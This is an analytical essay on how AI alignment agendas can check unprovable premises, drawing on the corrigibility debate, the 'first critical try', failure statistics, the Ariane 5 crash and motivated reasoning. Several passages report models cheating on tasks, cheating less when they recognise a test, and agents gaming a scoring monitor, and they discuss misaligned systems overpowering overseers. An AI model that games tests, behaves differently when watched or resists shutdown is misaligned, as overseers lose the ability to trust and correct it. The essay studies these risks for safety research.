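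Max Harms replied in more detail in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (October 2025). He agrees that trying to build a superintelligence that accepts correction would be reckless and would probably fail, but disputes only the claim that anyone can know it would fail. He imagines Yunna, an AI system of roughly human level whose many copies work together like a thousand very clever people. Its developers have trained it, imperfectly, to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it and shut it down. They can read its reasoning in ordinary language, specialists study its internal workings, and the team sets traps to catch misbehaviour. Harms asks whether an extremely careful team could start from there and improve the system step by step until it was fully corrigible.

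Harms groups Wentworth's reasons for failure into three and guesses how likely each is to ruin the project: 25% for a jump in capabilities, 50% for deception and hidden problems, and 70% for confusion about what corrigibility is. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. He describes this as thinking out loud. He also expects a system that has learned even imperfect corrigibility to help look for its own flaws.

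A commenter disputed this last expectation. Training can reward a model for output that sounds like an honest search for its own flaws, but it can't directly reward the search, and the commenter thinks faking the search may well be easier than doing it. Harms answered with the example of a student who keeps passing algebra tests. The student might be cheating or relying on a few tricks, but harder questions and closer supervision make that less likely, and at some point it's reasonable to say the student knows algebra. The reply was that people who measure one thing as a stand-in for another usually misunderstand how the two are related, so they may be as likely to revise their beliefs in the wrong direction as in the right one and would do better to ignore the measurement.

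Hsu and Arnesen's study partly supports both sides. Anyone who had assumed that test awareness makes models look safer would have corrected the scores in the wrong direction, as the commenter would predict. But the researchers discovered this by collecting more evidence about behaviour, as Harms would recommend. Their method needed access to the actual models, though, so the study better supports iterating on present models than predicting future ones.

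The case for assumption checks hardly depends on which of them is right. If "careful iteration will be enough" has an 11% chance of being true, it is an extremely vulnerable load-bearing assumption. Even if the chance were five times Harms's estimate, or 55%, there would still be good reason to write the assumption down and prepare for its failure.

*all technical alignment plans are steps in the dark*, an essay from March 2026, accepts that nobody can test a solution on superintelligent AI in advance. Critics often raise this objection to the large AI companies' plan, which is to experiment on the strongest present models and eventually hand alignment research to AI systems. But the essay argues that every technical plan has the same weakness. A theorist who reasons about ideal agents also relies on a picture of the world formed without observing a superintelligence, so changing methods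 doesn't remove the generalisation premise.

The essay objects that Wentworth treats whether iteration works as a fixed fact, when people's actions help determine it. It therefore proposes taking smaller steps into untested territory. Developers could test only models slightly more powerful than the last ones, and ideally wait to train a new model until they can show that the current one is adequately aligned and explain why. Strong defences could limit the damage from failures. Researchers could also build theories that predict what a new capability will bring, and check them against past models. In planning terms, smaller steps are a shaping action for the generalisation premise. The essay concedes that competition between developers would have to ease considerably first, and that great uncertainty would remain even then.

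Small steps help only if a small increase in capability brings a small change in the behaviour that matters, and it might not. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes testing two successive Anthropic models on a task where both sometimes cheated. With an added line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.1's cheating rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%, while Fable 5.2's fell from 34% to 7%. Four days earlier, peralice had described this reaction to being tested as something current models lacked.

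The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds up, it shows that a finding can stop being true between one version and the next. It also shows the benefit of a short loop, since an outsider noticed the change almost at once. She noticed it because the new model sometimes cheated where she could see it. If the model had never cheated when it might be observed, she would have had nothing to notice, even if it were only a small step from the previous version.

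### Short loops for failures that models already show

Researchers can study many alignment failures without waiting for future systems. In the Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten failures to fix, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false beliefs) and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). Each failure already had public benchmarks.

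Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. Once another AI system had approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then measured how far the method closed the gap between the model's score before training and a perfect score on each of three to five benchmarks. It averaged these results so that a method had to improve every benchmark to do well. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions, and they hid one more benchmark from the agents.

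For all ten failures, the agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods the researchers chose for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and reduced the target behaviour in nearly all the open-ended audits. When agents improved scores on a single benchmark instead of several, the gains did not generalise, which fits Christiano's warning about easily measured goals.

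The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Each agent score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck.

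In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The March 2026 essay recommends small steps like this, from one current model to a slightly stronger one.

A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported method. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

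These results are good evidence that feedback can be fast when a failure already occurs and someone has built a benchmark for it, but much weaker evidence about other failures. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training, and that benchmarks and audits are only proxies for misbehaviour in real use. If a failure is new, or was too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure, the agents have no benchmark to improve on. Other failures may appear only over days of independent work, which would make each experiment far slower than a 30-minute training run. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

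### Sorting premises by how researchers can test them

An alignment agenda usually contains some premises that researchers can test this week and others that they may be unable to test for years. It therefore makes more sense to ask how long the feedback loop is for each premise than for the agenda as a whole.

| How researchers can test the premise | Example |
|---|---|
| Now, on present systems | A training method makes an existing model less sycophantic without making it worse at mathematics |
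| By proxy | A deception detector will keep working as models become more capable |
| Only on the future system | A system that really could overpower its overseers will let them shut it down |

If researchers can test a premise now, they should usually test it. In the study by Chen and colleagues, an agent could find out within hours whether its method worked. A review that requires three researcher-months, like the one in the earlier calculation, would take far longer than the experiment and be less reliable. In such cases, an assumption check might at most remind a team to run a quick test it had overlooked.

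Proxy tests do provide feedback on the claim about the detector. Researchers can build the detector on an older model, try it on a newer one and record how often the results carry over. Chen and colleagues suggest a related exercise, training a forecaster to predict the failures of each generation of models from what researchers knew about the one before. A long record of this kind would be evidence about g, at least for steps of the size it covers.

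The record can't show whether the next step will resemble the earlier ones. An assumption check helps because it makes the group state what the proxy and the future system must have in common. For the detector, these assumptions might include that the stronger model represents a lie internally in a similar way, that training hasn't taught it to hide the signal, and that it doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test. The group can test some of these assumptions on present models, even though it can't test the premise itself.

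Tests on present systems can't settle the shutdown example, because no present system is in a position to overpower its overseers. Researchers can stage the opportunity, but a model capable enough to take it may also be capable enough to see that it isn't real. The first informative test could then be the first critical try. Until then, the group has only argument, indirect evidence and hedging, which an assumption check can help organise. Experiments are least able to replace a check in such cases, but it is also hard to tell whether the check was any good.

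The prospect of failures that appear only in future systems is therefore a reason to check premises that researchers can test only by proxy or only on the future system, but little reason to check the rest. How a premise can be tested can also change. A more capable model may let researchers test something they could previously only argue about, as happened with evaluation awareness. But when models get better at recognising tests, a benchmark that used to measure behaviour directly can become a doubtful proxy. A team that sorted its premises two years ago may still treat one as settled by a test that no longer works.

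## Few chances to test

Even if every result from present models carried over to future ones, an alignment group could still lack the evidence it needs, because it might get only a few relevant tests and might be unable to repeat the most important one. A carmaker can wreck thirty prototypes before it sells a car. If it could wreck only three, it would learn much less, however closely the crashes resembled real accidents. If the first bad crash would close the company, it could never use what it learned from that crash.

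### The first critical try

Yudkowsky made the best-known claim of this kind in *AGI Ruin* (2022), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He argues that alignment has to work on the first critical try, because a dangerously intelligent, misaligned system would kill everyone, leaving nobody to try again. He grants that researchers can learn many things from weaker systems first, and he thinks that with unlimited retries people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work. But he also thinks they have a deadline, because he expects five other developers to be able to destroy the world two years after the leading one can.

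*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, divides the alignment problem at the point where AI systems could kill everyone if they preferred to. Developers have to align a system before that point, and the alignment has to hold after it, as the book's website explains in *A Closer Look at Before and After*. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to schemes in which several superintelligences police one another. People could rehearse such a scheme at lower stakes, but they would have only one chance to carry it out for real.

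In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical try. But he objects that Yudkowsky often moves from this to a different claim, that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano expects people to learn a lot that way. However, he also expects companies to be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it in time. He thinks people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions. So even someone who is hopeful about experiments sees a need for something like an assumption check.

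Yudkowsky rejected Christiano's reading as a straw man in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (May 2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence). One commenter thought the two sides must disagree about how much of what people learn from weaker systems would carry over, which the post's arguments could not determine. Another, defending Yudkowsky, replied that he had always been asking whether people could learn enough beforehand, not whether they could learn anything. A third pointed out that having only one try does not by itself make failure likely, since each side in a war also gets only one try and one of them often wins.

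Joe Carlsmith (2024) made a similar point in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, using a bottle of water as an example. Anyone who takes a sip is making a critical try on the assumption that the water isn't poisoned, and could not learn from being wrong. Nobody worries, because the assumption is almost certainly true. Carlsmith adds that people sometimes get complex things right the first time, as with the moon landing, usually by practising in lower-stakes settings that are similar enough. He thinks much of the concern about AI is that no such settings will be good enough, which is separate from the claim that there is only one try.

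Irreversibility makes a plan depend more on a premise, but it doesn't make the premise more likely to be false. A group still has to assess that likelihood separately.

The check also has to cover whether there will be a critical try at all. Carlsmith ties the idea of a critical try to a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans. A single AI system might have this ability, or several systems might have it only if they coordinated. Many systems might also disempower people by seeking power separately, over a short or a long period. Carlsmith thinks people should try to keep the rest of the world strong enough that no single system ever has such an advantage. He thinks it is harder to keep a group of coordinating systems from having one, because people may need other powerful systems to defend against any one of them. Separate power grabs spread over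 a long period would at least leave people time to notice and correct each one.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a strategy along these lines for early AGI systems. Developers would give top priority to safeguards that let them catch and fix a misaligned model, much as bumpers keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers can learn from failures if the safeguards work, but the plan then depends on those safeguards. Yudkowsky's 2026 post gives the example of the Viking 1 lander, which engineers designed to accept software updates by radio after it reached Mars. An update they sent in November 1982 to protect its ageing battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could then receive no further updates, and the engineers never regained contact.

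Reviewers have questioned the 2025 book's assumptions about the period before the critical try. Lawfare called its thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, roughly the first two-thirds of the book retell a story developed mostly between 2005 and 2008, in which an AI's values warp as its capabilities explode. If capabilities grow more gradually, people will get more tries before a critical one. These objections make the number of useful tries uncertain, but they don't show that it will be large.

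Passing the first critical try may not be enough either, since more powerful systems could follow. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post noted that the risk would then have to shrink quickly from one try to the next. Suppose the chance of failure is 1/2 on the first try, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third, and so on. The chance of surviving nine tries is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 9/10, or one in ten, and it falls towards zero with more tries. If the risks are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of survival never drops below a half.

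### What a clean record can establish

Suppose a group runs n independent tests, and the system has the same unknown chance p of failing each one. The chance that it passes them all is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure:

Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n. The right-hand columns below compare a test that takes half an hour, like the training runs in Chen and colleagues' study, with one that can be run only once every two years.

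| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed at two tests an hour | Time needed at one test every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 45% | 2.5 hours | 10 years |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15 hours | 60 years |
| 300 | 1% | about 6 days | 600 years |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 2 months | 6,000 years |

The 45% means that a system with that failure rate would still pass five tests in a row about one time in twenty, so five passes are weak evidence against such a rate. It does not mean that the system probably fails nearly half the time. Someone who started out thinking every failure rate was equally likely would, after five passes, put the chance of failure on the sixth test at one in seven, which is still far too high if that test is a critical try.

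Tests are easy to overcount. A developer that puts 300 questions to one model may learn a good deal about that model. But if the premise is that a training method reliably produces honest models, the 300 answers count as something closer to one test, because they all come from one model trained that way. A developer that trains a new flagship model every six months gets ten such tests in five years. Even if all ten models turn out honest, the 95% upper confidence bound on the method's failure rate is 26%.

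The bound also assumes the tests match the conditions of use. Yudkowsky says aerospace engineers never claim statistical guarantees for a space probe, because tests on Earth don't sample the conditions of the flight. *A Closer Look at Before and After* gives the example of Newtonian mechanics, which had passed an enormous number of tests and would still have misdirected a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light.

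Engineers who can't run 300 launches instead divide the claim that a rocket will work into smaller premises, test those separately, and rely on theory to connect them. This can justify far more confidence than the bound suggests, but only if the list of premises is complete and each one is very likely to be true.

### Ten premises at once

Suppose a research agenda depends on ten independent premises, each 90% likely to hold. The chance that all ten hold is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A group that judged three of them correctly but overlooked the other seven would put its chance of success at 73%.

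If the group studies one premise until it is 99% sure of it, the chance that all ten hold rises only from 35% to 38%. To raise that chance to 90%, the group would need to be about 99% sure of every premise.

The same arithmetic applies to arguments that AI is dangerous. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) evaluates an argument with six premises. A reader who gave each premise a 90% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would give all six together about a 53% chance.

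Premises in a real plan are rarely independent. Suppose all ten depend partly on whether developers keep building AI systems roughly as they do today, which is 80% likely. If they do, each premise has a 98% chance of holding, and if they don't, each has a 58% chance. Each premise is still 90% likely overall, since 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.9. But the chance that all ten hold is now 0.8 × 0.98^10 + 0.2 × 0.58^10, or about 65%.

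In the extreme case, where the ten premises are either all true or all false, the chance is 90%. Correlation can also lower the chance. For example, an agenda might need an AI system that is capable enough to help with alignment research but not capable enough to deceive the people checking its work, and whatever makes one of these more likely may make the other less likely. If ten premises each had a 10% chance of failing and no two could fail together, exactly one would be certain to fail, so the agenda would fail too. So if each premise is 90% likely, the agenda's chance of success could be anywhere from zero to 90%.

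Positive correlation between premises helps a single agenda but makes its backups less useful. Christiano notes that hopes for alignment can be disjunctive, meaning that several approaches might each be enough. Two independent agendas that each have a 35% chance give a 58% chance that at least one works. If both rest on the same ten premises, the chance is still 35%. An assumption check should therefore look for whatever the premises have in common, which may not be on the list. In the example with the 80% chance, the group could study its ten premises one by one without writing down that developers would keep building AI systems the way they do today. If that were false, the agenda's chance would be less than half a percent.

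### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 made its first flight. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the cause to software that had worked well on the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. One of its functions aligned the system before launch. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that if the countdown stopped in its last seconds, the crew could restart it without realigning the system, which took 45 minutes or more. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would share software.

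During those 40 seconds the function calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can hold values up to 32,767. Ariane 4's flight path never brought the number near that limit, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The number exceeded the limit, the conversion failed, and the unit shut itself down, as its specification required after any such error.

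Ariane 5 carried a backup unit with identical hardware and software, but the backup had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second before the active unit. The designers had been thinking of random hardware faults, which would be unlikely to strike both units at once, but this fault was a design error in the software they shared. The main computer then read the active unit's error data as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the sharp turn tore the rocket apart.

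The engineers had considered this kind of error. They analysed every operation that could cause one and found seven variables at risk. To meet the computer's workload target of 80% of capacity, they protected four and left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety, and partners at several levels of the project agreed. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this reasoning, and the partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

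That omission explains why the tests missed the fault. The supplier tested the unit rigorously, in some respects beyond what Ariane 5 would demand, but only against its specification, so none of its tests simulated the new trajectory. A separate facility simulated complete flights, but with a software model of the unit. The project had planned to use the real unit there but decided against it in 1992, partly because it considered the unit already fully qualified. Ariane 4's flights could not expose the error either. By the formula above, 100 flights without this failure would put the upper bound on its probability at about 3% for Ariane 4, but would give no bound for a rocket that took a different path.

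The board made 14 recommendations. It told the project to switch off the alignment function after lift-off, to keep sensors sending their best available data after an error, and to run complete simulations with as much real equipment as possible. It also asked reviewers to do something close to an assumption check, by identifying every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it would receive and comparing each one with the limits on the equipment's use. It wanted outsiders to take part in the reviews and examine the substance of the arguments rather than confirm that someone had done the verification.

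### Would an assumption check have caught the error?

A check that only asked the engineers to list their assumptions and judge which could fail would probably have missed it, because they had already done that for this variable and would probably have given the same answer again. In the terms of Assumption-Based Planning, they had identified a load-bearing assumption but wrongly judged it not vulnerable.

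A more demanding check would have required someone to establish what the safety margin was based on and whether that still held for the new rocket, which would have meant comparing the variable's limit with Ariane 5's planned trajectory. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board thought that even a required statement of the unit's limits would have revealed the mismatch. External reviewers might have asked for the comparison, but the source code didn't explain why the variable was left unprotected, and the volume of documentation effectively hid the assumption from them.

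Hindsight makes the right question look more obvious than it was. The board knew which variable had failed, while the original reviewers had dealt with thousands of potential problems, and the board acknowledged that such errors are not easy to detect. One failure also can't show how reliably a check catches errors, since nobody counts the false alarms or the rockets that flew safely because a reviewer asked the right question.

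Ariane 5's engineers could also have tested the premise on the ground before the first flight, an advantage that an alignment group may lack. The board concluded that feeding the unit simulated signals from the planned flight would have exposed the fault. The engineers lacked a reason to run that test, and a good assumption check could have given them one.

An alignment group with ten model generations could likewise use an assumption check to decide what to test on each. If its deception detector has worked on four models that one company trained by similar methods, a fifth success on a similar model adds little. Asking what those four models had in common might lead the group to try the detector on a model trained quite differently. If no available model can test a premise, the group would have to judge it on the arguments alone.

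## Motivated reasoning that nothing corrects

A group that has to judge a premise by argument alone usually wants the premise to be true, since its members may have spent years on work that depends on it. In an operational plan, a bad result soon limits this wishful thinking, but an alignment agenda may produce no such result for years.

### How a wish shapes the list of premises

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) explained how wishes could distort reasoning through ordinary thinking. On her account, people who want a particular conclusion still try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, but they search their memories for material that supports the conclusion they want and don't notice that the search is biased. She was responding to a dispute among psychologists over whether wishes distort reasoning at all. In the 1970s, critics had argued that people who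 reach flattering conclusions may simply find them plausible, given what they already believe.

In one experiment, Kunda and two colleagues led some people to see introversion as desirable and others to see extraversion as desirable. They then asked each person for memories that showed how introverted or extraverted they were. People in the first group were more likely to recall an introverted memory first, and they recalled more of them. But facts still limited this effect. In a similar experiment, extraverts who had heard that introversion was an advantage rated themselves as less extraverted than they otherwise would have, but still as far more extraverted than introverts rated themselves.

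A researcher listing the assumptions behind her deception detector could make the same mistake. She remembers the two models on which it worked immediately, but not the one on which it needed a month of adjustment. Everything she lists is true, but she leaves out the assumption that the difficult model should have brought to mind.

Vague wording makes motivated reasoning easier. Kunda describes a study in which people were more likely to rate themselves above average on ambiguous traits, which each person can define in a flattering way, than on clear ones. The tendency weakened when the experimenters supplied specific definitions. An assumption check could apply the same remedy by stating assumptions as specific predictions. After a bad result, "a detector built on this model will catch 80% of planted lies in the next one" is much harder to defend than "interpretability will scale", which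 is compatible with almost any result.

Expertise doesn't reliably protect against motivated reasoning. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Dan Kahan, who studies how people's commitments affect their view of evidence, cites research in which expert scientists sometimes judged evidence by whether it supported the conclusions they hoped for. Most of the experiments Kunda reviewed, though, concern people's beliefs about themselves or someone they are about to meet. They show how a wish can bias a list of premises, but they don't measure how strongly it does so in a research field.

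### Sunk effort and peers' approval

Past effort may add to the wish. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students play an executive investing a company's money. Some chose which of two product lines to fund, while others learned that someone else had chosen. They all then saw how the two lines had done and divided a second sum between the lines. Students gave the most to the previously chosen line when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly. The usual explanation, as Simonson and Staw (1992) describe it, is that people try to justify a bad decision by committing more to it.

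Later studies of this finding have had mixed results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in the *Economics and Business Review*, repeated the exercise with 365 Polish speakers and found no sign of the effect. Participants put more money into whichever product was doing better, regardless of who had chosen it. The replication left out a step in which Staw's students briefly justified their first choice in writing. In an economics experiment, Martens and Orzen (2021), *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, found that people reacted differently to bad news when they were responsible for the investment and the news meant a financial loss. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw. Personal responsibility probably makes some people persist under some conditions, but the evidence doesn't support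 treating this as a law of behaviour.

Researchers invest mental effort more than money, and the evidence on effort used to be even weaker. In *Throwing good effort after bad*, Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of past effort on 36 people in a laboratory and 89 online. Participants decided whether to do mental arithmetic to advance imaginary projects, each with a stated chance of success that didn't depend on their answers. They were substantially more willing to do a problem for a project if they had already done one for it. However, each problem took a few seconds, far less than the five years a researcher might spend on an agenda.

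In Staw's design, participants also see clearly that their choice has failed. An alignment group may never get such clear evidence of failure, so it can carry on without having to explain anything away. If sunk effort matters for such a group, it probably matters most when someone has to decide whether the first ambiguous warning deserves a closer look.

Other people may reward persistence too. In four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that people rated decision makers as more competent, warm and confident if they increased their commitment after an earlier investment. Without the earlier investment, the pattern reversed. A researcher who announces that three years of work rested on a mistake may therefore lose some respect, although she deserves more for admitting it.

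Approval matters more when there are no results to judge by. A company can judge a database engineer by whether the records arrived intact, but a funder of alignment research often has to rely on the opinions of other researchers. Those best qualified to assess an agenda are often the people working on it, and they may have chosen it partly because they found its premises convincing. Ten favourable reviews may therefore reflect little more than one shared belief. Each new hire and grant makes the premises look better supported, although nobody has tested them.

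### Nine wrong predictions

In *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"*, Raymond Arnold (2024) describes seeing people talk themselves into a convenient premise. He was testing a planning workshop based on "Baba is You", a puzzle game in which players normally learn how things work by moving around and experimenting. Arnold instead asked participants to plan a whole level in advance and try to solve it on the first attempt. They wrote down each step with a probability and guessed how unfamiliar parts of the game would behave.

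Three junior alignment researchers did the exercise in separate sessions. Each studied a level and decided that it looked impossible unless some questionable assumption was true. Each gave that assumption about a 70% chance, carried out the plan and failed because the assumption was false. Each then did the same with a second doubtful assumption and a third. All nine assumptions were false, but the estimates stayed at about 70%, except for one that a researcher lowered to 60%.

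Eight of the nine estimates were 70% and one was 60%. If they had been well calibrated and independent, the chance of nine failures would have been 0.3^8 × 0.4, or about 2.6 in 100,000. Bad luck is therefore a poor explanation, but the calculation can't show whether the cause was wishful thinking, unfamiliarity with the game or general overconfidence.

The participants' reasoning had some basis, because they knew the level had a solution, which is some evidence for any assumption that would provide one. Suppose a player would normally give an assumption a 10% chance. By Bayes' theorem, she can raise that to 70% only if she thinks the level would have less than a 5% chance of having another solution if the assumption were false. A player who has just failed to see how a level works has little reason to be so sure. An alignment researcher has even less justification for this inference, because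 nobody has guaranteed that her problem has a solution.

Arnold wrote the post partly in response to Yudkowsky's complaint about people who say that everyone is doomed if an assumption is false, so they might as well assume it's true. It can make sense to choose a project because it would matter if the assumption were true, but that doesn't make the assumption any more likely.

Arnold's girlfriend later ran a similar exercise with other clever young people, who were also overconfident. One of their 90% predictions failed. Arnold then repeated his own exercise with a mix of younger and more experienced people from AI safety, several of them fairly pessimistic, and thought they did better overall. One planned the level correctly at the first attempt. Another failed but had given a suitably low estimate. A third, whom Arnold calls Bob, made three attempts at about 50% each. The account suggests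 that all three failed, which would happen to a well-calibrated person about one time in eight. Bob had expected to be surprised, but he still went wrong in ways he hadn't thought of, and he came away doubting long-term planning altogether.

The exercise had no control group of people who attempted the same levels without a reason to want a solution. Arnold doesn't know whether the first three people had practised calibrated estimation. The later group differed from them in both experience and outlook, so we can't tell which of these helped. Arnold also points out that puzzle levels are more counterintuitive than most of reality, though clearer and easier than real research.

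The first three researchers learned right after each attempt that their assumption was false, dropped it, and then trusted the next one almost as much. So fast feedback doesn't by itself fix overconfidence, at least not within three attempts. But it did remove each false assumption within one attempt, which is enough for many operational plans. A company with monthly tests can succeed even if its managers never get better at judging their own ideas. An alignment group without such tests stays overconfident and also keeps working from the false assumption.

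Practice at estimating may not solve the problem either. Arnold became good at a calibration game within a couple of hours, but the skill didn't transfer well to questions he cared about.

Dmitry Vaintrob, another alignment researcher, objected to the wider lesson that people drew from such exercises. He strongly disagreed with trying to write plans for the whole problem of making AI safe, because he thought nobody would have a good one. To him, the obvious lesson of the puzzles was to avoid having to solve anything complicated in one attempt, if at all possible. He compared the exercise to school chess, where children take very seriously the rule against touching the pieces while they think, while strong players in friendly games constantly move the pieces to show each other what they mean. He thought science advances mainly through better intuitions and ideas, and less through skill at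 following long chains of hypothetical moves.

Arnold agreed that real plans won't run from beginning to end. He still thought researchers should be able to explain clearly how their work fits into something that would solve the hard parts, and that too few can. He also thought they should pursue nearer goals with tolerable feedback and expect to change course. Vaintrob replied that Arnold's post was not the main example of what he was criticizing and that they largely agreed. His advice is sound wherever a group can arrange more attempts. But if only the first critical try can test a premise, the group has to plan ahead even if it is bad at planning.

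### Candidate genes for depression

Genetics has a well-documented case of a false premise that lasted for years. From the 1990s, many researchers looked for the causes of depression by picking "candidate genes", which seemed likely to matter because of what they do in the brain. They then compared these genes in people with and without depression, often a few hundred at a time. This approach assumed that researchers could guess the right genes and that a single variant would have an effect large enough to detect in such small samples.

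*The Genetics of Major Depression*, a review written in 2013, counted almost 200 genes that researchers had tested. A literature search on genetic association and depression returned more than 1,500 articles, but few research groups agreed with each other. One much-studied variant affects a protein that recycles the brain chemical serotonin. An analysis that pooled 39 studies and 6,836 patients estimated that the variant raised the odds of depression by 9%, while two smaller pooled analyses found no significant effect. The 39 studies averaged about 175 patients each, far too few to detect such a small effect reliably.

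In *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, Border and colleagues (2019) tested the 18 genes that earlier work had studied at least ten times, using samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. These genes were no more associated with depression than other genes. The researchers concluded that the early hypotheses were wrong and that the many reported associations were probably false positives. Depression is still partly heritable. Matthew Keller, the senior author, explained in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist?* (2019) that many variants influence it, each with a minuscule effect.

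A false premise can keep producing encouraging results. Eighteen genes with at least ten studies each make at least 180 studies. Even if none of the genes mattered, a 5% significance threshold would give about nine positive results. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a 2026 review, notes that studies in this tradition often had modest samples and flexible analyses, with several outcomes to choose from. If each study looked at five independent outcomes, it would have a 23% chance of at least one false positive, and about 41 of the 180 studies would have one. If journals also preferred positive results, these would make up an even larger share of the published studies.

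The error became clear once samples were large enough for a negative result to be informative. Genome-wide methods also let researchers compare the favoured genes with all the others, so the test no longer depended on anyone's guess about which genes mattered. None of this required the original researchers to change their minds. Doubts about the approach had been in print for years without ending it. *A Systematic Review of Candidate Genes for Major Depression* (Norkeviciene, Gocentiene and colleagues, 2022) searched for candidate-gene studies from July 2012 to March 2019. That period began around the time of the sceptical review and ended in the month when Border and colleagues' paper first appeared online.

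Nobody has shown that motivated reasoning caused this. Small samples, selective publication and a plausible biological story could have produced the same literature even if the researchers had no stake in the answer. The field had hundreds of results, but each was too noisy to test the premise they all shared. An alignment group that publishes a steady stream of small experiments on present models could be in the same position. The geneticists eventually solved this by studying more of the people they wanted to understand, but an alignment group can't do the same with future models because they don't exist yet.

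### When advocates write the list

The people who list an agenda's premises usually want the agenda to succeed. This is a serious objection to the claim that assumption checks can partly replace feedback, because the bias that makes the checks necessary also affects them. The bias may do the most damage to the most important checks, since researchers are often least willing to question the premises whose failure would end the agenda.

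A check exposes a false premise only if someone lists the premise and someone then judges it doubtful. Suppose a neutral group would have a 60% chance of listing it and a 50% chance of doubting it once listed, which gives the check a sensitivity of 30%. If wishful thinking halves both chances, sensitivity falls to 7.5%. In the earlier invented example, the check would still be worth doing if a false premise would waste all of the agenda's work, but not if two-thirds of the work would keep its value.

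A biased check can also reassure people who should stay worried. If a premise has a 30% chance of being false, and a check catches only 7.5% of false premises and never rejects a sound one, a clean result should lower that 30% only to about 28%. If the group takes the result as approval and stops looking for ways to test the premise, the check has done harm that the earlier calculation left out.

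People who think that a failed agenda could contribute to a catastrophe have an unusually strong reason to want the truth, and Kunda found considerable evidence that wanting to be accurate makes people think more carefully. But the reward for accuracy may come in ten years, while an encouraging progress report brings benefits this year. Some researchers may also have reasons to prefer pessimism, such as having argued for it in public. Motivated reasoning could make their lists of assumptions too long, just as it makes optimists' lists too short.

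Outside reviewers have less to lose from a negative verdict, but they may still not be neutral. Białek and colleagues mention work on an "interpersonal" sunk-cost effect, in which people were more likely to keep eating a bland cake because somebody else had put time, effort and money into baking it. A reviewer who knows how hard a group has worked may be similarly generous. Handing a decision to someone new doesn't clearly solve the problem either. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of replications, records a mixed outcome for a 2022 study of this remedy.

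Reviewers from far outside the field have fewer loyalties, but they also know less about it, which makes a missing premise harder for them to spot. Reviewers from inside the field may depend on the same funders as the group they are reviewing. The group could partly address this by asking outsiders to write their own list of premises before they see the official one. A premise that appears only on the outsiders' list is a good one to question first.

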